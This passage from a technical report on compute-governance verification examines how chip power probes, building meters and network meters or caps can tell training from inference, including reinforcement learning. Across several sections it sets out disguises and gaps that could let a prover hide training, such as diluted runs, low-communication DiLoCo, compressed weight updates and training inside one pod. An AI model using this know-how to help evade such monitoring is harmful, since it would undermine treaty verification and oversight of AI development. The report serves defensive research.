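The 3.06 per cent rate is an average over the permitted work that the researchers chose. They acknowledge that their collection leaves out inference services with many simultaneous users, which would probably make up much of the work in a fleet licensed only for inference. The collection also contains no reinforcement learning. A verifier would therefore have to remeasure both false alarms and missed training on the kinds of work its own fleet runs.

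## What do power probes and network counters outside the chip add?

The chip's own counters are slow, and a prover who controls the host machine can falsify them. Instruments on the cables outside the chip can avoid both weaknesses. A power probe measures the current the chip draws as it computes, and a network counter measures the data the chip exchanges with other machines. If these instruments are sealed, the prover can change their readings only by changing the work itself, because the readings don't pass through the host.

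### A current probe on one chip

The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used is a flexible coil that senses the magnetic field around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200. It responds to changes in current but not to a steady flow, so it shows how the chip's power use varies, not how high it is. They recorded seventeen language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights each, and twenty-five other workloads, in stretches of five seconds:

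| Type of work | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Inference | 170 |
| Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights | 170 |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights | 170 |
| Gradient accumulation, which adds up several gradients before each optimizer update | 170 |
| Non-AI work, such as sorting, and an idle chip | 250 |

The classifier reduces each of the 930 recordings to 30 features. Of these, 22 describe how the signal divides among fast and slow fluctuations, and 8 describe its rhythm over time. None depends on the signal's absolute strength. The classifier then applies two random forests in turn, as Rahman and Tajdari's program does.

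On models left out of the examples, the classifier was 97 per cent accurate. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Because training makes up more than half of the recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp also report a macro-F1 score, which gives the three classes equal weight. For each class, the F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct:

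F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro-F1 score, which is the average over training, inference and non-AI work, was 0.955 out of 1, so the high accuracy reflects good performance on all three.

### Why the optimizer update leaves a dip

During the forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices. It uses each number many times after reading it from memory, which keeps the arithmetic units busy and the current high.

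The optimizer update reuses almost none of the data it reads. In Adam, a common update method, the training program keeps two running averages for every weight. To update each weight, the chip reads it, its gradient and the two averages, performs about a dozen operations, and writes back the new weight and averages. If each value takes two bytes, the chip moves 14 bytes per weight, or roughly one operation per byte. The memory cannot deliver data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so the current drops until the update ends.

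For a model with 14 billion weights, the update moves about 196 GB. The H200's memory transfers up to 4.8 TB per second, so the dip would last about 41 milliseconds. The probe would take about 400,000 readings in that time.

### Why a much slower probe works almost as well

An instrument needs at least two readings per cycle to record a fluctuation, so a probe that takes 10 million readings a second can follow fluctuations of up to 5 million cycles a second (5 MHz). Gargiulo and Kulp found almost all the useful information at much lower frequencies. Fluctuations above 20 kHz made up 1.5 per cent of the signal's power during the optimizer update and less than 0.5 per cent during the forward pass, the backward pass and inference. The differences between these phases were clearest below 200 Hz.

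They then repeated the test at lower sampling rates, down to 1/256 of the original:

| Readings per second | Fastest fluctuation recorded | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 4.9 MHz | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 305 kHz | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 76,000 | 38 kHz | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 19 kHz | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Even the lowest rate, 38,000 readings a second, captures nearly the whole range below 20 kHz, so accuracy fell by only two percentage points. Accuracy was higher at that rate than at 76,000, which suggests that differences of this size are partly chance. The lowest rate is below the 44,100 readings a second used for music CDs, so a verifier would not need a laboratory oscilloscope for every chip. It would also shrink each five-second recording from 49 million numbers to about 190,000.

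### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways and made 680 recordings of it. They tested one classifier built only from ordinary recordings and another built from those plus recordings of the three disguises not being tested.

| Disguise | Detected by the ordinary classifier | Detected when only this disguise was new |
|---|---|---|
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
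| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Hardest disguise, with a separate check for the dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The main classifier summarises all five seconds together. In the hardest disguise the optimizer update takes up only about 1 per cent of that time, so it barely changes the summary. The separate check looks for the dip alone:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median level)

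If the signal's median level is 100 and its lowest 20-millisecond average is 32, the depth is 0.68, about the typical value for the hardest disguise. The check labels a recording as training if the depth exceeds a threshold and most of the signal during the dip lies below 10 kHz. The threshold was 0.32 for the classifier that had seen three disguises. Without the frequency condition, the check would also label a chip that briefly went idle as training.

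Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold so that the check would not flag any ordinary inference or non-AI recording, so testing on those same recordings could not reveal false alarms. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, a few false alarms appeared.

### The limits of one chip

Every recording came from a single H200, so the results do not show whether the classifier would work on a second H200 or on another model of chip. The inference recordings also contain only prompt processing, so the classifier was never tested on token-by-token text generation, which is a large part of what a commercial service does.

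Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings made with the same GPU model and probe type. The classifier built without examples of disguised training flagged only 2.4 per cent of prompt processing, but it missed every window of a run that mixed training with inference. The one built with such examples caught that run but also flagged all the prompt processing. A verifier could not have known beforehand which failure to expect.

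### Checking a chip against its declared work

A verifier might avoid this problem by learning what the permitted work looks like on the monitored chip. Scher and Thiergart suggested that an inspector could review the code to confirm that the chip was running approved inference, and record the chip's power draw at the same time. Later, the verifier would check that the power draw still matched the recording, without seeing the code again.

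Kimpson tested a version of this with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a set of examples at random until each one is separated from the rest. Unusual examples take fewer splits to separate, so the number of splits shows how much a new window differs from the examples. Kimpson built the forest from examples of declared prompt processing, text generation and idling, but none of training. It still flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows that contained hidden training.

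Kimpson then ran the detector continuously over a day of new recordings. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time. The detector raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour, which would be 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. The language model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million weights.

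An alarm in this scheme means only that the chip did something undeclared. A new version of the inference software could trigger one, so inspectors would have to make new recordings whenever the operator's permitted work changed. The recordings would also have to span several days. When Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of text generation, it flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

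Inspectors must also be sure that no training takes place while they record. Otherwise, the check can learn to accept training and fail to raise an alarm when it should. Kimpson recommends testing the check from time to time with known training that closely resembles the permitted work.

### One meter for a whole building

Fitting a probe to each of 10,000 chips would take a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* examines whether a single meter on the building's power supply could detect training instead. Such a meter cannot resolve the optimizer updates of individual chips, but large training runs also have a slower cycle. About once a second, the chips compute together and then use less power while they exchange results.

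The chips in a training run slow down at the same moment, so their power swings add up, whereas the swings of independent chips partly cancel out. For 10,000 chips, the combined swing is about 10,000 times that of one chip if the swings are synchronized, but only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) if they are independent.

The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links become congested, so the detector has to track it. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second slices and measures how strongly power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then finds the path through the slices that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for each jump in frequency. Training scores highly because its frequency changes slowly. Inference in the simulation has no lasting rhythm, so no path stays strong for long.

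In the simulation, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day for each building. Over a full day, a stricter version caught 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run.

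The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second blends the high and low parts of the cycle, which reduced detection to 32 per cent.

All these results come from simulated power traces. The researchers simulated training with a published model, but it did not cover inference, so they devised that part themselves. Permitted work with a regular cycle, such as running a large batch of test questions through a model, could also trigger the detector. Some data centres may install batteries to protect the electricity grid from the power swings that training causes. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

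Training has a recognisable pattern in readings from both the probe and the building meter. Power is less useful for measuring the amount of computing, because the energy per operation varies so much. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a verifier with a perfect power meter on an A100 could fail to rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the chip's full-speed output in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. It fell to 0.059 if the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions and the operator faced other restrictions.

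### Why copies of a model communicate during training

A network meter relies on a different feature of training, the exchange of gradients between copies of a model. To train faster, developers run several copies on separate groups of chips and give each copy different data. Each copy computes its own gradient, and the copies average their gradients before the optimizer update so that they all make the same change. If one copy's gradient for a weight is 0.4 and another's is 0.2, both use 0.3. Without this exchange, the copies would become different models.

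Copies that serve users don't need this, because each copy's answers don't depend on the others. Each copy only receives prompts and sends back replies.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights. In training, each copy has a gradient of two bytes for every weight, which it both sends and receives at each step:

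671 × 10^9 weights × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10^12 bytes in each direction

If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second.

For inference, they consider a unit of 72 chips, each of which handles up to about 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, the unit's traffic is:

72 chips × 10,000 tokens a second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes a second

Rounded down to powers of ten, training needs 10^11 bytes of traffic a second and inference needs 10^6, a 100,000-fold difference. Even if a step took 100 seconds instead of the assumed 10, training would still need more than 10,000 times as much traffic as inference.

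Network traffic differs between training and inference only in what passes between copies of the model. The chips that run a single copy of a large model also exchange a lot of data during inference, so the verifier has to measure at the boundary of each group of chips that runs one copy. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that traffic between two servers may pass only through the nearest switch, so a meter higher up in the network can miss it. A meter at the entrance to the data centre would miss gradients that never leave the building.

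### A test with two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s. For training, they fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights and a smaller one with a different architecture. For inference, they generated text, images and short videos.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB a second |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB a second |
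| Image generation | Up to about 700 kB a second |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB a second |
| Text generation | About 10 kB a second on average |

Training produced 2 GB of network traffic a second, about 200,000 times as much as text generation, which is close to the theoretical estimate. Some of this gap comes from the set-up. During training, each server held only part of the model, so the servers exchanged weights as well as gradients. The model used for text generation fitted on one server and needed no such exchange.

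Image and video inference could have set off the alarm, because pictures contain far more data than text. Image generation produced the most traffic but stayed below the alarm threshold of 1 MB a second. However, the service handled only one request every two seconds. If traffic grows in proportion to requests, one request a second would exceed the threshold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore recommend adjusting the threshold to the type and volume of inference at each site.

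Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the threshold, but the verifier could allow for this because, unlike gradient exchange, loading happens rarely and sends data in one direction. A verifier-controlled server could also check the weights before passing them on.

The monitor exported the servers' own traffic counts every 15 seconds, and the researchers usually averaged them over five minutes. A short burst can fall between two readings of the traffic rate, so they added an alarm for any total above 2 GB in an hour. This limit needs adjusting for each site too, because an image service running at 700 kB a second would transfer 2.5 GB in an hour and trigger the alarm.

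The experiment offers encouraging evidence that training and inference look different on a network, but it was small. Production systems use dozens or thousands of chips and combine several ways of dividing up a model. The monitor was also software on the prover's own machines, so a dishonest prover could have falsified its reports as easily as the chip's counters. A real deployment would need equipment that the prover cannot alter.

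### Training with less communication

The low-communication run used a method called DiLoCo, in which each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the other. The servers then exchange their weight changes and combine them into a common update. In this experiment they did so every 500 steps, which reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The alarm still detected the run because each exchange exceeded the threshold by a factor of more than 100.

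The DeepSeek-R1 calculation suggests this would hold for a larger model. Dividing 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second by 500 gives an average of about 540 MB a second, still nearly 400 times the traffic of the 72-chip inference unit.

The margin may shrink as methods improve. Newer versions of DiLoCo exchange the model piece by piece, which replaces large spikes in traffic with a steadier flow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a version in which the copies of the model no longer wait for one another. The finished models performed about as well as models from ordinary training. Against these methods, a limit on total traffic would be more reliable than a test for spikes.

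These methods could also let a developer spread a run across many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers might do this to avoid registering their hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has expanded its definition of a cluster that must register to include any with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s (*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*).

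Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training the largest models over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough chips to do it before 2030. This expected shortage is less reassuring for a verifier whose prover already owns thousands of chips in data centres.

### When inference needs a fast network

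Some inference systems also send large amounts of data between groups of chips. Operators often process prompts on one set of machines and generate replies on another, so the first set must send the second its KV cache, the intermediate results the model keeps for every token of the prompt.

In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured how quickly a server produces these results. A server with eight H200s produced about 0.8 to 60 gigabits a second, depending on the model and prompt length. The upper figure, 7.5 GB a second, is more than the training traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, so a meter between the two sets of machines would raise an alarm on ordinary inference.

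The operator could solve this by keeping both stages within the same group of chips, so that only prompts and replies cross the boundary, but this would restrict how it arranges its machines. Newer model designs reduce the problem but do not remove it. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the newer models in the study produced between 2.6 and 8.3 gigabits of data a second, hundreds of times the limit of 1 MB a second.

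### Capping the traffic

A meter alerts the verifier when traffic exceeds a threshold but doesn't slow it, so the verifier must then investigate. Because a cap slows the traffic directly, it can hinder forbidden training even if nobody responds to an alarm. But a cap that is too low also hinders permitted work, whereas too low a threshold on a meter only causes false alarms.

Scher and Thiergart proposed dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips could communicate freely within a pod but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. This would require suitable network equipment, cameras and inspections, but no new chips and no access to the operator's code.

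Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a cap of 1 MB a second, which they judge would stop their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, proposes a much higher cap in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design. It would allow each pod of 72 chips 1 gigabit (125 MB) a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the two caps would have these effects:

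| Task | Cap of 1 MB a second | Cap of 125 MB a second |
|---|---|---|
| Serve text at full speed from 72 chips (1.4 MB a second) | Slightly too slow | Well within the cap |
| Load the model at one byte per weight (671 GB) | 7.8 days | 1.5 hours |
| Send one set of gradients (1.34 TB) | 15.5 days | 3 hours |

Either cap would severely slow ordinary training across pods, which has to exchange a new set of gradients every few seconds. The higher cap leaves much more room for inference, but also for training methods that communicate rarely.

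Lucid Computing therefore adds a second obstacle. A router would send each request to a random pod, and pods could not contact one another directly. The design aims to prevent anyone from training a model with 60 trillion weights, about ten times the company's assumed size for a current leading model. Even by a low estimate, training such a model would take 480 TB of memory, while each pod has 13.5 TB of its fastest memory. The operator would have to split each copy of the model across about 36 pods and pass intermediate results between them, but the router would send most of those results to pods that could not use them.

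Lucid Computing estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long. A higher cap would reduce the slowdown, to about 35 times at 10 gigabits a second. The slowdown also depends on auditors assigning pods to routers at random. An AI model produced the analysis behind these figures, and the company, which has an interest in the result, had not built the system or tested it against attacks when it published the design.

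The design also does not cover training that fits inside one pod, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is a large gap. By Lucid Computing's own figures, a pod can perform about 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP of training per second. At that rate, it would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 40 days without exchanging gradients with another pod. Smaller pods would take longer, but 128 H100s, the pod size in Scher and Thiergart's example, could still reach the limit in about three months.

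A network meter or cap at the pod's boundary would not reveal such a run. Probes that measure electrical current might detect it, because the chips inside would still perform optimizer updates. The verifier would first have to show that these probes work on more than one chip, then install them inside the pod.

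## What does reinforcement learning look like to the hardware?

Reinforcement learning combines inference with training. Which chips show which pattern depends on how the developer divides the work among them.

### One cycle, step by step

Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, describe a typical system as a generator that writes answers, an environment that scores them and a trainer that changes the model. For a model learning to write software, one cycle runs as follows:

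1. The generating chips write several answers, usually 8 or 16, to each problem in a batch.
2. The environment runs each answer against a set of tests and gives it a reward.
3. The training chips run the answers through the model again, forward and backward, to compute a gradient.
4. The training chips apply the optimizer update.
5. The training chips send the new weights to the generating chips, a step called weight synchronisation.

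Step 3 needs a measure of how good each answer was. The most common open method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others for the same problem:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of four answers pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.5. The update makes the two passing answers (advantage +0.5) more likely and the two failing ones (−0.5) less likely. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, this happened with 55 per cent of the problems, so the generating chips had to produce many more answers than the trainer could use.

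Each step strains a different part of the hardware.

| Step | Hardware at work | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generate answers | Generating accelerators | Memory bandwidth, or arithmetic when reading long inputs |
| Score them | Ordinary processors running tests, or accelerators running a model that acts as judge | Processor capacity and start-up delays |
| Compute the gradient | Training accelerators | Arithmetic and the network between them |
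| Change the weights | Training accelerators, sometimes with the host computer's memory | Memory bandwidth |
| Send the weights | Network between the two groups | Network bandwidth |

An experiment by Nvidia researchers supports the view that arithmetic is often not what limits speed. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), reducing the clock speed of 32 H100s by 39 per cent during both generation and training lowered the number of tokens processed per second by only 6 to 12 per cent.

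Accelerators can sit idle during scoring. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that waiting for slow tools, such as document search, can take up more than half of the execution time. Coding tasks need at least one sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, per answer. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 answers at once, they exceeded their account's limits and some sandboxes took an hour to start.

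### How much of the work is generation?

Several teams have measured the share of each cycle that goes into rollouts:

| Source | What it measured | Share for rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| *RollPacker* (2025) | Time, on 32 Nvidia H800s | About 70% |
| *ROSE* (2026) | Time, for models that act in many steps | Over 70% |
| *History Rhymes* (2025) | Time, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
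| Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | Energy, for the final training stages of a reasoning model | 87% |

In *RollPacker*'s measurements, scoring took another 5 to 13 per cent of the time and training 21 to 23 per cent.

Generation takes up a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the chip-hours. Generating a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for 2 / (2 + 6), or 25 per cent, if the trainer uses every token once. Discarding rollouts raises that share. In one run, Chen and colleagues discarded 60 per cent of rollouts, many of them unfinished. If all had been full length, generation would have needed 5 operations for every 6 in training, or 45 per cent of the total. A verifier who counts operations might therefore attribute most of a run to training even though inference dominates its chip-hours.

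### Three ways to divide the chips

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three layouts. The same chips can alternate between generating and training, separate groups of chips can take turns, or separate groups can work at the same time. The table gives the pattern each layout should produce. The entries are predictions based on how the systems work, unless marked as measured.

| Reading | Same chips alternate | Separate groups take turns | Separate groups overlap |
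|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Falls as answers finish, then rises for training | One group rises as the other falls | Steady in generators, bursts in trainers |
| Memory | Contents change at each switch, with traffic to the host | Roughly constant in each group | Roughly constant in each group |
| Utilisation | Chips go idle one by one (measured), then all work together | Generators go idle one by one; trainers are idle during generation | Nearly constant in generators; trainers idle 30–75% of the time (measured) |
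| Traffic from trainers to generators | Little or none on the network | A burst of weights while both groups pause | Weights after each update, in a burst or a slower stream |

In all three layouts, the training chips also exchange gradients, as in ordinary training.

**The same chips alternate between generation and training.** Some answers are far longer than others, and training cannot begin until the last one is finished, so chips that finish early sit idle. In *RollPacker*'s measurements, utilisation peaked near 80 per cent at the start of generation and fell to zero on each chip as its answers finished. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the generation phase. *RL in the Wild* (2025) also recorded one chip at zero utilisation while another was still generating. Idle and inefficient time made up 17 to 40 per cent of GPU hours in the runs that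 *TIDE* (2026) examined.

The switch to training should also show in memory, though it may be hard to detect. For each weight, a common setup keeps a two-byte copy for computing, a more precise four-byte copy, and two four-byte running averages for the optimizer. That makes 14 bytes per weight, or 420 GB for a model with 30 billion weights, before counting gradients. Generation needs only the two-byte copy (60 GB) and room for the KV cache. *TIDE* describes how such systems move data off the chips and back at every switch. With 32 chips, each would hold about 13 GB of training state, which its link to the host could move in roughly a fifth of a second. A counter read once a second could miss the transfer. Total memory use might not change much either, because the generator can fill the free space with its cache.

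**Separate groups take turns.** While one group works, the other waits, so one group's power draw should rise as the other's falls. The contrast may be weaker than expected, because Nvidia's default settings keep the clocks near their maximum even when a chip is waiting. A controller built by Sharma and colleagues slows waiting H100s from 1,980 to 345 MHz and leaves working ones at full speed, which seems to have cut the energy used per token by 8 to 13 per cent. An operator who used it to save electricity would also make the phases easy to see in the clock counter.

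The handover should also be visible. In the systems that *When Shards Fly* (2026) studies, both groups stop until every generator has installed the complete new model. A verifier with meters on both groups would expect activity in both to drop at the same time while traffic between them jumps.

**Separate groups overlap.** The generators keep producing answers while the trainers train on earlier ones, so some rollouts come from slightly old weights. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) used 48 H100s for generation and 80 for training. After every optimizer update, the generators paused briefly to receive the new weights, then continued their unfinished answers. The model reached the same reward about twice as fast as with the usual method of alternating between generation and training. Chen and colleagues say overlapping is standard in open-source reinforcement learning and consider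 strict alternation too wasteful for large runs. A verifier should therefore expect overlapping groups in most large runs.

The generators in this layout should closely resemble a busy inference service. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system that starts a new request as soon as an answer is finished, so the load stays constant. The trainers' load is much less steady. In Chen and colleagues' four runs, the trainers spent between 30 and 74 per cent of the time waiting for answers. The split of chips between generators and trainers also varies. Chen and colleagues used three times as many generators as trainers in one run and equal numbers in another, whereas Sharma and colleagues used up to four times as many trainers as generators.

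### Power readings that point to the wrong chips

The most detailed published power figures come from Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison and colleagues estimate that during reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the H100s generating text drew about 600 watts each. The H100s training the model drew only 130 to 220 watts each, because they were idle about 75 per cent of the time.

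For comparison, the same paper's energy and GPU-hour totals imply about 650 watts per chip during pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from text. By average power, the generators looked like chips in pretraining, while the trainers looked nearly idle. A rule that treats high power as a sign of training would therefore pick out the generators instead of the trainers.

Shorter windows would help. If a waiting H100 draws about 70 watts, the trainers must have averaged between 310 and 670 watts while they were working:

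(130 − 0.75 × 70) / 0.25 = 310 watts

(220 − 0.75 × 70) / 0.25 = 670 watts

The usual signs of training should appear during these bursts, but they may look different. In at least two of their runs, Chen and colleagues kept the optimizer's data in the host computer's memory. The chip may then have to wait for the host during the optimizer update, so the dip in current could be longer than the one Gargiulo and Kulp recorded, or have a different shape.

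In a recording from *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other AI systems, pretraining kept four GPUs busy almost continuously, while reinforcement learning used them in frequent short bursts. The recording covers only one session of each. It also includes all the time the agent spent on the task, so some of the gaps may have come from the agent preparing its next run.

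The pattern can also change within a run. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, response length and the number of tool calls both roughly tripled as the model learned. In another, a single response took 7,500 seconds. The cycle therefore lacks the regular timing of ordinary training, in which every step processes a similar amount of data.

### Why the weight transfer is the most specific sign

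The generating chips look most like inference, and the training chips look like ordinary training with long interruptions. Neither pattern proves that reinforcement learning is taking place. The most specific sign is a repeated flow of weights from one group of chips to another, because the generators in reinforcement learning need a new version of the model every few minutes and an inference service normally does not.

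With Chen and colleagues' largest group of generators, the flow occurred about every four minutes. The trainer needed 512 answers per update and the generators delivered 1.95 a second, so each cycle took about 263 seconds.

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion weights, stores each in one byte, and updates the generators every five minutes. Each copy of the model must receive:

10^12 bytes / 300 seconds ≈ 3.3 GB a second

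That is about 2,400 times the 1.4 MB a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated for 72 chips serving text.

The gap is even larger in the published run. Its model had 235 billion weights, which the generators stored at one byte each. If the trainers sent the whole model after every update, each of the 24 copies received about 0.9 GB a second on average. At two bytes per token, the answers the trainers used came to at most 0.13 MB a second from all 24 copies together.

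The transfer usually takes much less time than the interval between updates, so its peak data rate is higher than its average. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists reported transfer times for models of about a terabyte. Two systems take at most 10 and 20 seconds, while another takes 740 seconds, which is too long for an update every five minutes. A transfer of 1 TB in 20 seconds would run at 50 GB a second.

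The transfer takes longer over slow connections. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, on computers in many places. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that sending the model's 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average, which works out to about 74 MB a second.

The pause in generation is a less reliable sign than the traffic, because it depends on the software:

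- The generators in *Motif 3* (2026) stop briefly and keep their caches, so they can resume immediately.
- Sharma and colleagues' system recomputes the caches after some updates, which should cause a short burst of arithmetic.
- In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each generator finishes its current batch before loading the new weights, so the pauses need not coincide.
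- *AsyncFlow* (2025) can send the weights through the host computers' memory and network while the accelerators continue working.

In *AsyncFlow*'s case, a meter on the fast links between accelerators would miss the transfer, so the verifier would have to measure the host network too.

### How small can the update be?

The trainers do not have to send the whole model, because most weights still round to the same value after an update. Developers usually run models in BF16, a two-byte number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its value before the rounded number changes. For a weight of 0.05, that is about 0.0002. A typical reinforcement learning update changes it by about 0.000003, so it would take around 65 updates in the same direction to change the rounded number. The trainer keeps the small changes in its more precise copy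 of the weights.

Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99 per cent of the rounded weights stayed the same from one update to the next, so the trainer could send only the changed weights and their positions, and the generators could rebuild the model exactly. In a test over the public internet, with generators in many parts of the world, the average update for a model with 7 billion weights shrank from 14 GB to 108 MB, a factor of about 130.

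Hu and colleagues found similar savings in larger models. Across four models with 8 to 671 billion weights, they calculate that compressed updates would be 60 to 101 times smaller than the full model. On 128 H100s with a slow network, sending only the changes cut the transfer time for a 106-billion-weight model from 45.6 to 2.26 seconds, even without the extra compression.

With one-byte weights, the rounding is coarser, so fewer weights change. Hu and colleagues found that 0.0655 per cent of the weights in a 30-billion-weight model changed per update. If the same share changed in a model with a trillion weights, that would be 655 million weights. Sending each new value in one byte and its position in four bytes would take about 3.3 GB per update.

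| What the trainers send every five minutes | Size | Average flow | Compared with 1.4 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 3.3 GB a second | 2,400 times |
| An update 100 times smaller | 10 GB | 33 MB a second | 24 times |
| Changed two-byte weights, compressed | 20–33 GB | 66–111 MB a second | 47–79 times |
| Changed one-byte weights, uncompressed | 3.3 GB | 11 MB a second | 8 times |

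The last two rows are estimates, extrapolated from measurements on smaller models to a model with a trillion weights. They suggest that a ratio of 24 is realistic, but that a developer who uses one-byte weights could get well below it.

Sending updates less often would reduce the flow further. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98 per cent of weights were unchanged after eight updates. One combined transfer would then contain at most 2 per cent of the weights, whereas eight separate ones would contain about 8 per cent in total. The average flow would fall to roughly a quarter, but the generators would use older weights.

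All the compact updates in the table would fit within Lucid Computing's proposed limit of 125 MB a second for each pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap of 1 MB a second would be a much greater obstacle, since even the 3.3 GB update would take almost an hour.

With a ratio of 8 or 24, volume alone is weak evidence, because a service that produces images or moves KV caches between machines can also send that much. The timing and direction of the traffic could be better evidence. In reinforcement learning, every copy of the model needs the same update, the data flows from the trainers to the generators, and the pattern repeats throughout the run. A service that starts extra copies at busy times also loads weights, but only onto the new copies. These differences follow from how the systems work, and a developer could make them harder to detect by sending the updates slowly or to different copies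 at different times.

Hashes of the weights could also reveal an update, however small. If the generating chips stored these hashes, as Shavit proposed for training chips, the hashes would change after each update that altered a stored weight. During ordinary inference, they would stay the same until the operator installed a new model.

### When the transfer is tiny or stays inside the server

LoRA makes the transfer small without compression, because the trainer changes only the added weights. If there were a billion of these, a thousandth of the trillion weights in the example, an update would take 2 GB at two bytes each, or about 5 times the token traffic. The hashes of the original weights would not change, so the verifier would have to hash the added weights too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name LoRA and reinforcement learning as methods that network limits might fail to stop, but tested neither.

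When the same chips generate and train, the weights may not cross the network. Hu and colleagues note that the transfer then usually stays within a program or a server. A meter at the edge of the pod would record little more than problems coming in and scores going out or coming back. The verifier would have to monitor the chips themselves for the alternation between generating and training. A developer who chose this layout to avoid detection would probably train more slowly, given the idle time that *TIDE* measured and the twofold advantage that Piché and colleagues found for overlapping groups.

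## Can existing detectors find reinforcement-learning training?

Nobody has published a test of whether existing detectors can find reinforcement-learning training. Researchers recorded other kinds of training when they built these detectors, so the reported accuracy figures do not measure how often the detectors would catch reinforcement learning. For now, a verifier can only infer the likely result from how these systems work and from experiments on similar cases.

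### What the researchers recorded

The 867 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari list fall into five categories, none of which is reinforcement learning. In 180 runs, a model learned from fixed examples. Another 72 trained copies of a model on several chips, 152 split one model's weights across several chips, 42 used LoRA, and 421 were disguised.

Gargiulo and Kulp released a dataset of all their recordings, including 510 of ordinary fine-tuning and 680 of disguised fine-tuning, but none of reinforcement learning. The newest test, which Kimpson published on 24 November 2026, used 62 runs and also didn't include reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that their network method may not work for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning combines a lot of inference with a little conventional training. They leave that analysis to later work, along with the question of whether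 training that escaped the limits would make a model much more capable.

Sharma and colleagues measured the power draw of reinforcement learning to save energy, and Morrison and colleagues measured it to estimate environmental impact. Neither group tested a workload classifier on its readings.

The closest substitutes are two of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises. One presents continual learning as an inference service, and the other dilutes training by surrounding each batch with 2 to 20 times as much inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised work detected 57 per cent of the continual learning and 52 to 60 per cent of the diluted training. Adding examples of other disguises to its training data raised detection to 100 per cent for continual learning and 87 per cent for diluted training.

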